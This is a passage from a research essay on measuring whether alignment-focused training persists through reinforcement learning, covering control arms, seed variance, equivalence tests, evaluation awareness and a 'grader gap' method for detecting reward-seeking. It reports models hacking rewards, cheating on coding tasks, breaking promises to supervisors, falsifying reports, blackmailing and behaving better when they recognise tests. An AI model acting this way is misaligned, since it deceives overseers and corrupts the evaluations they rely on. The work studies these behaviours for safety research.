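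Jagadeesh and colleagues more carefully separated the effect of the training conversations' subject matter from the effect of the rest of the training. They intervened in RL rather than pretraining, but their evaluation design would work for either. They replaced 5% of a standard RL mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary RL. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. On 53 tests built independently of the training data, the model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9 points. Its scores improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 of the 53 tests and declined significantly on three.

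They then restricted the special conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, they left out health and science, and the model still improved on health tests. A pretraining experiment could copy this by removing one subject from the documents and testing the model on that subject. It could also use tests that other people wrote, which would avoid the problem in Tice and colleagues' study, where one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

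### Measuring throughout the run

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open reproduction of earlier work by Anthropic, plots the rates of reward hacking and misalignment over the steps of an RL run on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. Having both curves helps researchers compare two arms that learn at different speeds. Suppose the control starts hacking at step 40 and the treated arm at step 80, and each becomes misaligned soon afterwards. At step 60, the treated arm's documents seem to have prevented misalignment. If the researchers instead compare the arms when both hack half the time, they may find no difference, because the documents delayed the hack without changing what the model learned from it. Comparisons by step and by hacking rate are both worth reporting.

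A value can also rise in one stage before RL and fall in the next. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74) from the model's internal activations on the preference data, without training the model. If the method works for other dispositions, researchers could check beforehand whether their post-training data will counteract the intervention.

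### Rates near zero

If RL makes a behaviour very rare in every arm, a test can no longer tell the arms apart, which researchers call a floor effect. Log-odds can't recover information that the sample doesn't contain. To avoid infinite values, Højmark and colleagues estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs k times in n responses as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If a behavior never occurs in 300 responses, the smoothed estimate of its rate is 1/302, or −5.7 in log-odds. Two models with true rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 would usually both show no occurrences and get the same estimate, even though one misbehaves a hundred times as often. The researchers ran into this problem with Kimi K2.5, an open model. One coding habit was almost absent from one of their tests, and the resulting uncertainty was so large that the average for that test meant little.

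A better remedy is to write each scenario at several levels of pressure, so that at least one level keeps the control's rate of misbehavior well away from 0% and 100%. Researchers who choose the level by looking at the control's responses must use new responses for the measurement itself. Otherwise they will tend to choose levels where the control misbehaved by chance, and the treated arm will look better than it is.

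### Written reasoning

RL on mathematics and code teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, so a comparison of the same arm before and after RL may set quick answers against reasoned ones. The simplest precaution is to test every checkpoint twice, once with an immediate answer and once with the same amount of reasoning allowed.

Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recall the documents, so an effect that grows during RL could come from better recall rather than a stronger disposition. Højmark and colleagues considered both this explanation and the possibility that later checkpoints learn more from documents, and concluded that neither was enough to explain their results.

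A model's reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but a poor substitute for measuring the action itself. In tests designed to elicit reasoning about graders, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any reasoning about the grader.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If a is the share of scenarios that it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

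r = a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_real

where r_test is its rate in scenarios it takes for tests and r_real its rate in those it takes for real. Suppose two arms both misbehave in 5% of recognised tests and 40% of the rest. The control recognises 20% of the scenarios. The treated arm recognises 70%, because it was trained on thousands of documents about AI systems in exactly this kind of situation. The measured rates are 33% and 15.5%, although the two models would behave identically in real use.

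If RL does not change those recognition rates, the full 17.5-point gap will persist, and the researchers will credit the documents with a lasting improvement in character. If RL raises recognition to 90% in both arms, both rates will fall to 8.5% and the intervention's effect will seem to have been erased. Evaluation awareness can therefore create a false appearance of persistence or hide real persistence. Documents about AI safety are especially likely to cause this problem because they resemble the tests.

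Evaluation awareness changes a lot during training. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* used five safety benchmarks to measure how often models mention that they might be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially in SFT, fell sharply in DPO and rose again in RLVR. The pretraining rate may be low partly because base models rarely comment on their situation at all. OLMo 3.1 32B Think, which differs from its predecessor only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, mentions being tested roughly twice as often. The post builds on work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that this awareness inflates safety scores.

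The rise during SFT and fall during DPO match the pattern Sun and colleagues found for safety-related values. The two studies measured different things and weren't designed for comparison, so the match may be a coincidence. It would also occur if part of the apparent change in values were a change in test recognition.

Researchers can measure whether the model in each arm recognizes that it is being tested, using both its written reasoning and its activations. Activations matter because a model may not mention what it has noticed. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor at Anthropic that detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes with Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Dropping every transcript that mentions a test is a weaker check, since the remaining transcripts may differ between the arms.

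Better still, researchers can run an experiment with two versions of each scenario, one with an added sign that it is a test and one with details copied from real use. If the gap between the arms appears in only one version, they have probably measured whether the models recognise a test. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of being graded. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes such an attempt. The suppression mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and produced no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but a pretraining experiment would need to repeat the test in each arm.

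### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might behave well throughout RL because its aims match its developers' or because it is aiming for a high score. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a scorer in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in deployment. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model act alike.

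Stating in the prompt that the grader and user have different preferences doesn't reliably show which one a model is trying to satisfy, because a capable model may suspect a trick. In one attempt, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between grader and user as a test. The researchers therefore used synthetic documents to change what the model believed before the test began.

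They started with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. A second set reverses the two. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set and give both copies the same programming tasks. If R is the rate of comprehensions, the grader gap is

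gap = log-odds of R(grader prefers comprehensions, other prefers loops) − log-odds of R(grader prefers loops, other prefers comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the opposing authority. The opposing authority is necessary because models infer what one authority wants from what another wants. When the researchers tried documents about a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

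The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half for each authority. The documents described the authorities' preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, because the model might have imitated that AI. With three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, the experiment needed 36 copies of each checkpoint. The researchers used four checkpoints from an RL run on o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training.

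Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other authorities. Gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the broken-promise task, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on coding exercises in a realistic agent setting and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

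The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing a task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise to the supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
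| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning from documents that the grader rewards completion as it had before seeing any documents, possibly because RL had already taught it to expect that reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and keep the subject prominent. The two checkpoints differed in the same way in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

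### How well the controls work

The gap measures relative influence. In a simple model, the grader's preference moves the log-odds by g in its direction and the other authority's preference moves them by d in the opposite direction, so the two copies differ by 2(g − d). A growing gap could therefore mean that the model gives more weight to the grader or less to the other authorities. Conflicts between users and the leadership can't distinguish these explanations, because their gap would stay flat if both lost influence equally. The EU law is more informative because it was a weak authority from the start and had little influence to lose, yet the grader's advantage over it also grew. This suggests that RL increased the grader's influence.

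The researchers also applied the method to models with known loyalties. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority every time, but on the other three tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader, and they note that its gaps did move towards users. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is more trustworthy for measuring changes in a model's loyalties than for measuring its absolute loyalties.

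A further check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the cheats, so the models seem to have learned a general sensitivity to graders as well as specific cheats.

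The main result still comes from a single RL run on mostly short tasks. The researchers also assume that training on the documents changes little besides the intended belief. They did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated prompts, and the side effects that Nutter and colleagues measured make this a concern. But side effects common to both copies would cancel out in the gap, which is an advantage over ordinary SDF.

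### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 as part of a training course. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo's checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so the experiment could measure the effect of that stage. RLVR did not make Olmo side more with its grader.

Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, as vigji concludes. It probably had much less RL than o3, and its earlier post-training included safety examples that the o3 checkpoints lacked. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean the settings were wrong. Recall of the documents during tasks stayed low in some of their own tests too. Olmo may also have a less definite concept of its grader than an OpenAI model has. The gap can be small outside OpenAI's models, as it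 was for Kimi K2.5 even after training that rewarded cheating.

A positive control would help show whether the null result reflects Olmo or the documents. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo models that learned to hack their rewards in the open reproduction of Anthropic's work are obvious candidates. If the same documents produced a large grader gap in those models and none in the ordinary Olmo, the null result would be good evidence about the ordinary Olmo. If they produced no gap in either, the problem would be the documents.

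### Using the grader gap in a pretraining experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether documents about well-behaved AI make a model less likely to become a reward-seeker. They would train a control and a treated arm through the same RL, then make two copies of each arm at several checkpoints and teach the copies opposite facts about the grader. The effect of the early documents is

E = grader gap in the control − grader gap in the treated arm

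If RL raised the gap from 0.5 to 3.0 in the control and from 0.4 to 1.2 in the treated arm, E would grow from 0.1 to 1.8. The documents would have had almost no effect before RL but would have reduced how much RL raised the gap.

Both copies of an arm get the same prompts, so a general tendency to behave well in tests does not by itself produce a gap between them. The copies can be discarded after testing, and the RL run continues from the unaltered model. Training one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens would take about three quarters of an H100 hour, at the efficiency implied by Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs. Training 36 copies at each of four checkpoints, for each of three seeds in two arms, would take roughly 650 H100 hours. Even with testing added, this is a small addition to the compute used for the RL.

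The main danger is that the early documents change how well a model learns from the later ones. A model in the arm already trained on a lot of synthetic text about AI might learn the facts about the grader better or worse, and that alone would change the arm's gap. Researchers should test recall in both arms, both during the tasks and with direct questions, and include a pair of authorities that doesn't include the grader.

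Højmark and colleagues think the approach could measure other dispositions, such as sycophancy or a secret loyalty. They are less confident that it will work on future models, which may detect that a belief is inconsistent with their other knowledge. Developers could probably train even current models to detect such beliefs, so the method works best on models that haven't been trained to do so.

### Effects that return under further training

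An intervention can seem to have no effect after RL but still influence the model later. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. It includes resistance, a model's tendency to keep its pretrained behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster when it is later trained against its alignment.

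Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Let D₁ be a large pretraining set, D₂ a much smaller alignment set and D₃ a tiny set of later examples. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, but at very different rates:

loss of compression on D₂ ≈ k × loss of compression on D₁, where k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

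If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, later training damages the alignment a thousand times faster than it damages what the model learned in pretraining, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. In their experiments, performance after further fine-tuning fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

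This would favour pretraining interventions, because documents spread through pretraining would help shape the behaviour that a model drifts back to, and RL would have a weaker pull. But the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which is what a persistence experiment varies. It is also unclear what counts as one dataset. Alignment documents that make up 1% of pretraining could be treated as part of a huge dataset or as a fairly small dataset of their own, and the theory's predictions differ between the two cases.

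According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the evidence for rebound is that models trained on more good examples start out better and deteriorate faster when researchers fine-tune them on bad ones. This may have a simpler explanation. A model that starts out better has more room to get worse, and bad examples would teach bad behaviour whether or not the model tended to return to its pretrained behaviour.

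Fine-tuning on a neutral subject is a cleaner test. Suppose RL brings both arms down to 5% misaligned choices, and fine-tuning on chemistry problems then raises the control to 25% but the treated arm to only 8%. In that case, RL had hidden the effect of the early documents without removing it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used chemistry training in a similar way, but after SFT rather than RL. Researchers would need to try more than one neutral subject, and to check the models' abilities each time because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following the test.

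### Resistance to harmful training

A harsher test is to try to make the model misbehave and measure how much effort this takes. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this kind of robustness "persistence". They prompted models to give bad medical advice. Across five health tests, the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the model with ordinary RL, and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model with beneficial-trait RL. Instructions to be careful and helpful raised both scores by about 0.09, so beneficial-trait RL had not made the model harder to steer in general.

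They also fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Test | Model before any RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model with beneficial-trait RL. Rebound would predict the opposite, with the better-aligned model losing more of its alignment. However, the comparison model had no RL, and the researchers acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary RL might entrench good behaviour just as well.

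In a pretraining experiment, both arms would go through the same RL, which removes that doubt. Researchers could fine-tune each arm on increasing numbers of harmful examples and plot the log-odds of misbehaviour against the number of examples. If the two curves stay parallel, the pretraining documents only lowered the treated arm's starting log-odds of misbehaviour. If the treated arm's curve rises more slowly, the documents made the model harder to corrupt, which could happen even if the two arms were indistinguishable at the end of RL.

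## Controls, repeated runs and statistical error

Every test of persistence compares a treated arm with a control, so the result depends on what the control model trained on in place of the documents. It also depends on chance, because two runs of the same recipe can produce noticeably different models. Several of the main experiments had only one run per arm.

### What each control arm rules out

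| Control arm | What a gap between it and the treated arm rules out | What could still explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | That ordinary post-training alone produces the behaviour | Extra training on any text |
| Same number of neutral tokens | That extra training on any text produces it | The topic of the documents, whatever they say about it |
| Same topic, opposite message | That the topic alone produces it | A change in the opposite-message arm only |
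| Same content as conversations | That the format makes no difference | Unequal amounts of text to predict |

OpenAI's comparison model had no extra training, which suits a developer deciding whether to add the document stage. Researchers need a control trained on neutral text to isolate the effect of the documents' content.

Neutral text still can't separate the documents' message from their topic. A model that has trained on thousands of documents about AI and blackmail may be quicker to notice that a situation involves blackmail, whether the AIs in those documents resisted or gave in. An arm with the opposite message has the same topic. Let g be the rate of good behaviour in an arm. If the two sets of documents are equally persuasive and the effects add up,

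message effect = (g_aligned − g_opposite) / 2

topic effect = (g_aligned + g_opposite) / 2 − g_neutral

Suppose the neutral arm behaves well 60% of the time, the aligned arm 75% and the opposite arm 73%. A team without the opposite arm would credit the aligned message with a 15-point improvement, but the formulas give 1 point to the message and 14 to the topic. OpenAI's chat tests, where both kinds of document did at least as well as none, look more like this example than like one where the aligned message improved behaviour. In the Dispatch experiment, the message clearly had a larger effect than the topic. After ambiguous SFT, Baines and colleagues' largest model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time with Charter documents, 5% with Coin documents and 37% with neutral text, which gives a message effect of 42.5 points and a topic effect of 10.5.

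The assumption of equal persuasiveness may be wrong. If a story about a scheming AI works as a warning, it shifts the model's behavior in the same direction as the aligned documents do, and the formulas include that shift in the topic effect. One of O'Brien and colleagues' control sets kept the invented token and the tempting situations, but the AI behaved equally well inside and outside the marked mode, so the token meant nothing. A persistence experiment could address the problem in a similar way, by including documents that describe the same dilemmas but leave out what the AI did.

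The arm with conversations tests whether developers could get the same benefit from ordinary training examples. Researchers would turn each document into an exchange in which a user describes the situation and the assistant responds, and insert it at the same point in training. The amount of training is hard to match across arms because training on conversations usually computes the loss only on the assistant's words, as Nutter and colleagues did when they trained base models this way. Models given the same number of tokens may therefore learn to predict very different numbers of them.

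A control for RL itself can also help. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and then used RL to fix some remaining faults. Their control run received random rewards. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and stayed flat with random ones. In a persistence experiment, a random-reward run from each arm would show how much of any erosion comes from changing the weights at all and how much comes from the behaviour the real reward reinforces.

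### Same RL settings, different training data

Arms with identical RL settings still learn from different data, because each model writes its own responses. Many RL methods have the model answer each problem several times and reinforce the responses that score above the group's average. If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. With five responses and a success rate of p, the chance that a group is informative is

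1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

The chance that five responses to a question include both correct and incorrect answers is 94% when the success rate, p, is 50%, but only 41% when p is 90%. *PRIOR* (2026), which put two versions of a vision model through the same RL, used 512 questions per update and five responses per question. At those settings, a model with a 50% success rate on every question would learn from about 480 questions per update, and one with a 90% success rate from about 210. Documents that happened to improve a model's mathematics could therefore halve the number of questions it learns from during RL.

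The same applies to misbehaviour. If a model cheats in 20% of its attempts, 67% of its groups of five will contain a cheat that RL could reward, compared with only 5% if it cheats in 1% of attempts. The main comparison should include this difference, but researchers could measure its effect by adding an arm in which a copy of the treated model trains on the control's responses and scores. If the gap closes in that arm but not in the normal treated arm, the documents' effect persisted because of what the model tried during RL. This arm can only supplement the main comparison, since training on another model's responses isn't ordinary RL and may be less stable.

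Researchers should hold constant the problems and their order, the scorer, the number of responses per problem, the sampling temperature, the length limit, the learning rate and the number of updates. The responses, their lengths and the GPU hours will inevitably vary. Some recipes discard uninformative groups of responses and draw new problems to replace them. With these recipes, researchers can hold constant either the set of problems or the number of informative groups, but not both.

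The choice of reference model for the KL penalty can decide the result. In the ideal case, RL with this penalty ends at the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. If both arms used the control as their reference, they would then end as the same model, and the design itself would erase the intervention. The natural choice is to use each arm's own starting model, but the treated arm's starting model already contains the documents' effect, so a strong penalty helps to preserve it. Baines and colleagues used no penalty in their RL on the fictional Python 4. Running both arms with and without the penalty would show how much of the persistence comes from it.

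### Three sources of error

The measured gap can differ from the true one because of the responses the models happened to give, the prompts the researchers happened to write, or the training runs that happened to produce the models. Roughly,

variance of the gap = 2p(1 − p)/N + w²/W + 2s²/R

Here p is the rate of the behaviour, N the number of responses per arm, W the number of prompts and R the number of training runs per arm. The standard deviation of the gap across prompts is w, and the standard deviation of the rate across runs is s. Each term shrinks only when its own count (N, W or R) increases, so collecting ten thousand responses to one prompt from one pair of models does not reduce the second and third terms.

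*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the first two terms on ordinary benchmarks. Comparing two models question by question on the same test removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many answers to each question reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Wang finds that randomness in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions, so repeated sampling is worthwhile. But a test built on a single blackmail scenario gives no estimate of w, however often researchers repeat it.

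The Nemotron blackmail rates after RL, 32.5% for the midtrained model and 45% for the control, show how much the third term can matter. With 400 responses each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.325 × 0.675/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. The 12.5-point gap is 3.7 standard errors, which looks conclusive. This calculation treats the two models as the only ones of interest, though. Suppose that repeating the training would move each model's rate by a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error becomes

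√(3.4² + 5² + 5²) = 7.9 points

and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. More responses would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be 7.1 points.

With R runs per arm and 400 responses from each run, the standard error of the gap between arms is 7.9/√R. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of D at the 5% significance level, R must be at least (2.8 × 7.9/D)². The table lists the required R for different amounts of variation between runs.

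| Standard deviation between runs | Standard error with one run per arm | Runs per arm to detect 12.5 points | Runs per arm to detect 6.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 points | 7.9 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 points | 14.5 | 11 | 43 |

These numbers are slightly too low unless the researchers already know the variation between runs. If they must estimate it from the same few runs, the four in the middle row becomes five.

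### Measured variation between runs

The fullest public evidence on seed variation in pretraining comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was stable across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option question, that means two models trained with the same recipe choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers in accuracy. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, so a team monitoring the loss would have had some warning. Measures of gender bias varied a lot between seeds, which the researchers attributed to unreliable tests.

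Capability after RL is often fairly repeatable. *PRIOR* reports average accuracies of 69.6% and 67.5% for its two starting models over three seeds each, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an error margin of 0.02 for final performance over three runs.

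Dispositions seem to vary more between seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning after RL, using three seeds for each of two reward schemes. When the reward was for accuracy, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant by that run's own controls, so a study with only one seed could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

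O'Brien and colleagues saw the contrast between capability and disposition within the same runs. Instruction-following improved steadily whatever the seed, but misalignment appeared at widely different points. If misalignment spreads completely in one run and not at all in another, the average of 50% describes neither. The standard deviation is also a poor summary of such outcomes, so researchers should show every run. A few clean runs are weak evidence of safety. If an intervention fails in one run out of five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and it would take 14 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

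The Dispatch results accidentally provide an estimate of how much midtraining results vary between runs. Each amount of Charter documents had its own control, trained on a matching amount of neutral text. After ambiguous SFT, the four 27-billion-parameter Gemma controls chose the Charter's crew 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, with no steady trend as the amount of text grew. The standard deviation is 7.7 points for these controls and 4.7 for the 12-billion-parameter ones. Each rate comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about one point. The runs were not exact repeats, but they suggest that the 5 points assumed for the blackmail example is realistic. The larger Dispatch effects remain clear after allowing for this variation. For example, the 32-point gap between the 27-billion-parameter Charter model and its control would still be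 almost three standard errors.

Noise also depends on the measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same SFT with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any difference between recipes they were trying to explain. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek. A behavior that occurs almost every time varies little between runs, so researchers can't apply an error estimate from one test to another.

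### Cheaper repetition

The obvious economy is to train one base model per arm and branch several RL runs from it. Let e be the standard deviation that comes from everything before RL, and r the standard deviation that RL adds. With B base models and K RL runs from each, the variance of an arm's average rate is

e²/B + r²/(B × K)

Branching reduces only the second term. If e is 4 points and r is 3, a single complete run has a standard deviation of 5. Five RL runs from one base model reduce that to 4.2, while two complete runs reduce it to 3.5. Branching also makes the error look smaller than it is. The five runs would have a standard deviation of about 3, so the standard error calculated from them would be 1.3 points, when the real one is 4.2.

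The pretraining seed is a neglected source of variation, but it can account for most of the variance in a result. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy five times to work out whom pronouns refer to, and measured gender bias. Each copy's average bias score varied between copies with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Roughly four fifths of the variance in these averages therefore came from pretraining, and repeated fine-tuning of one copy would have missed it.

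Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing where possible, so that each treated model and its control start from the same pretrained copy. Random variation that affects both models then cancels out of the gap between them. If ρ is the correlation between paired rates, the run-to-run variance of the gap falls from 2s² to 2s²(1 − ρ). Late insertion pairs the arms automatically. Differences in how strongly the same documents affect different base models don't cancel, and only several pairs can reveal them. Their Multi-Bootstrap method calculates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test questions and recalculating the result each time. Two or three seeds are too few to resample this way.

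For late insertion, researchers have little reason to branch from a single midtrained model, because the document stage takes little compute. With a seven-billion-parameter model and the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, repeating that stage for every run would add less than 1% to the total. Researchers could also generate new documents for each run, because the documents are a sample too. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 120-billion-parameter model on a new draw of 300 million tokens, its rate of risky advice after SFT was 26%, compared with 21% for the original.

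### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers running a persistence experiment can choose among tests, checkpoints, system prompts and two persistence ratios, which gives them many ways to find a result. Even if the documents have no effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and twenty have a 64% chance. A team can avoid this by deciding before training on one main test, one checkpoint, the expected direction of the effect, the number of runs, how to treat unreadable answers and the smallest effect that would matter.

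Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target for one aim of their RL stage, which was to make the model obey an instruction to think in English. Compliance rose by 9.1 points, which they report as a real improvement that fell short of the target. Without the target, they could easily have presented the same increase as an unqualified success.

Baines and colleagues also recommend fixing some simple checks in advance, after two problems in their own experiments. In the first version of Dispatch, the Charter did not always determine a single crew, and models then fell back on the cheapest candidate, which mixed the two motives. In the Python 4 experiment, success rose on problems whose reference solutions used rules that SFT had not demonstrated. The models had found ways to solve these problems without those rules, although the rise made it seem that they had adopted them.

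### Evidence of no persistence

A gap that is not statistically significant after RL may mean that the effect has gone or that the experiment was too small to find it. Equivalence testing distinguishes the two. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would regard as negligible. They may conclude that no meaningful effect persists only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the possible results include these:

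| 90% interval for the gap after RL | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 18 points | The effect persists and is large enough to matter |
| 1 to 4 points | Some effect persists, but it is negligible |
| −2 to 3 points | No meaningful effect persists |
| −12 to 14 points | The experiment can't tell |

The last row shows the interval that one run per arm would give if the measured gap were 1 point and the standard error 7.9 points. That interval includes the full 12.5-point gap from the blackmail test, so it would be wrong to report that RL had erased the effect.

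Showing that an effect has disappeared takes more runs than detecting one. With the same 5-point variation between runs and a true gap of zero, an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points requires about 22 runs per arm, compared with four to detect a gap of 12.5 points. A large effect before RL reduces the number of runs needed, because the margin can be set as a fraction of that effect. If the documents produced a 36-point gap and the question is whether RL removed at least three quarters of it, the margin is 9 points and about seven runs per arm are enough.

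A narrow interval around zero is evidence of erasure only if the same test found a clear gap before RL. The test must also be able to detect a gap afterwards, so researchers should avoid floor effects and include a positive control, such as a model trained to have the disposition after RL. If the test can't distinguish that model from the untreated arm, its failure to distinguish the treated arm is only weak evidence of erasure.

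## From small models to frontier training

Enough runs and good controls can establish whether an intervention persisted in the models tested, but developers want to know whether it will persist in a much larger one. Tice and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² operations to pretrain each model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, a ceiling more than 4,000 times higher. Several quantities grow with that increase in scale, and each could strengthen or weaken persistence.

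| What grows | How it could weaken an intervention | How it could strengthen one |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models learn faster from RL | Larger models may learn more from the same documents |
| Pretraining tokens | Other text about AI dilutes the documents | Longer pretraining gives the model more context for understanding them |
| Number of documents | Repetition and near-duplicates add little | More situations and genres can appear |
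| Length of RL | A rare bad behaviour has more chances to earn a reward | A common good behaviour has longer to become more common |
| Variety of RL | Some environment is more likely to reward the opposite behaviour | The good behaviour gets practice in more settings |
| Ability | The model can find cheats that a small one can't | The model can apply the documents' principles to new cases |

### The dose

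In the midtraining-only version of Tice and colleagues' experiment, 500 million tokens of synthetic documents made up 1% of 50 billion tokens of text. Suppose a developer wants the same effect in a run of 15 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the text, the developer needs 1% of 15 trillion, or 150 billion tokens. If it depends on their number, 500 million may do. The two answers differ by a factor of 300, which is the ratio between the two amounts of text. A formula covers both cases and those in between:

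D_large = D_small × (T_large / T_small)^γ

Here D is the number of synthetic tokens and T is the total number of training tokens. The exponent γ is 0 if only the number of documents matters and 1 if only their share of the training data matters. A γ of 0.5 would require 8.7 billion tokens.

Keeping the documents varied is probably a bigger obstacle to the larger dose than money. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for roughly 20 million tokens of documents, so 150 billion tokens would cost about $600,000 at the same rate. But at 500 tokens each, that is 300 million documents, about 40 times as many as Tice and colleagues generated of each kind, and the generated documents may become repetitive.

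The developer could repeat a smaller set instead, but the right number of repetitions may depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained small models on limited sets of text. With Wikipedia-derived text, 36 repetitions gave a lower prediction loss than 24 in a 35-million-parameter model, while 24 did better in an 80-million-parameter one. These models are tiny and prediction loss does not measure a disposition, but the better repetition count changed when model size little more than doubled.

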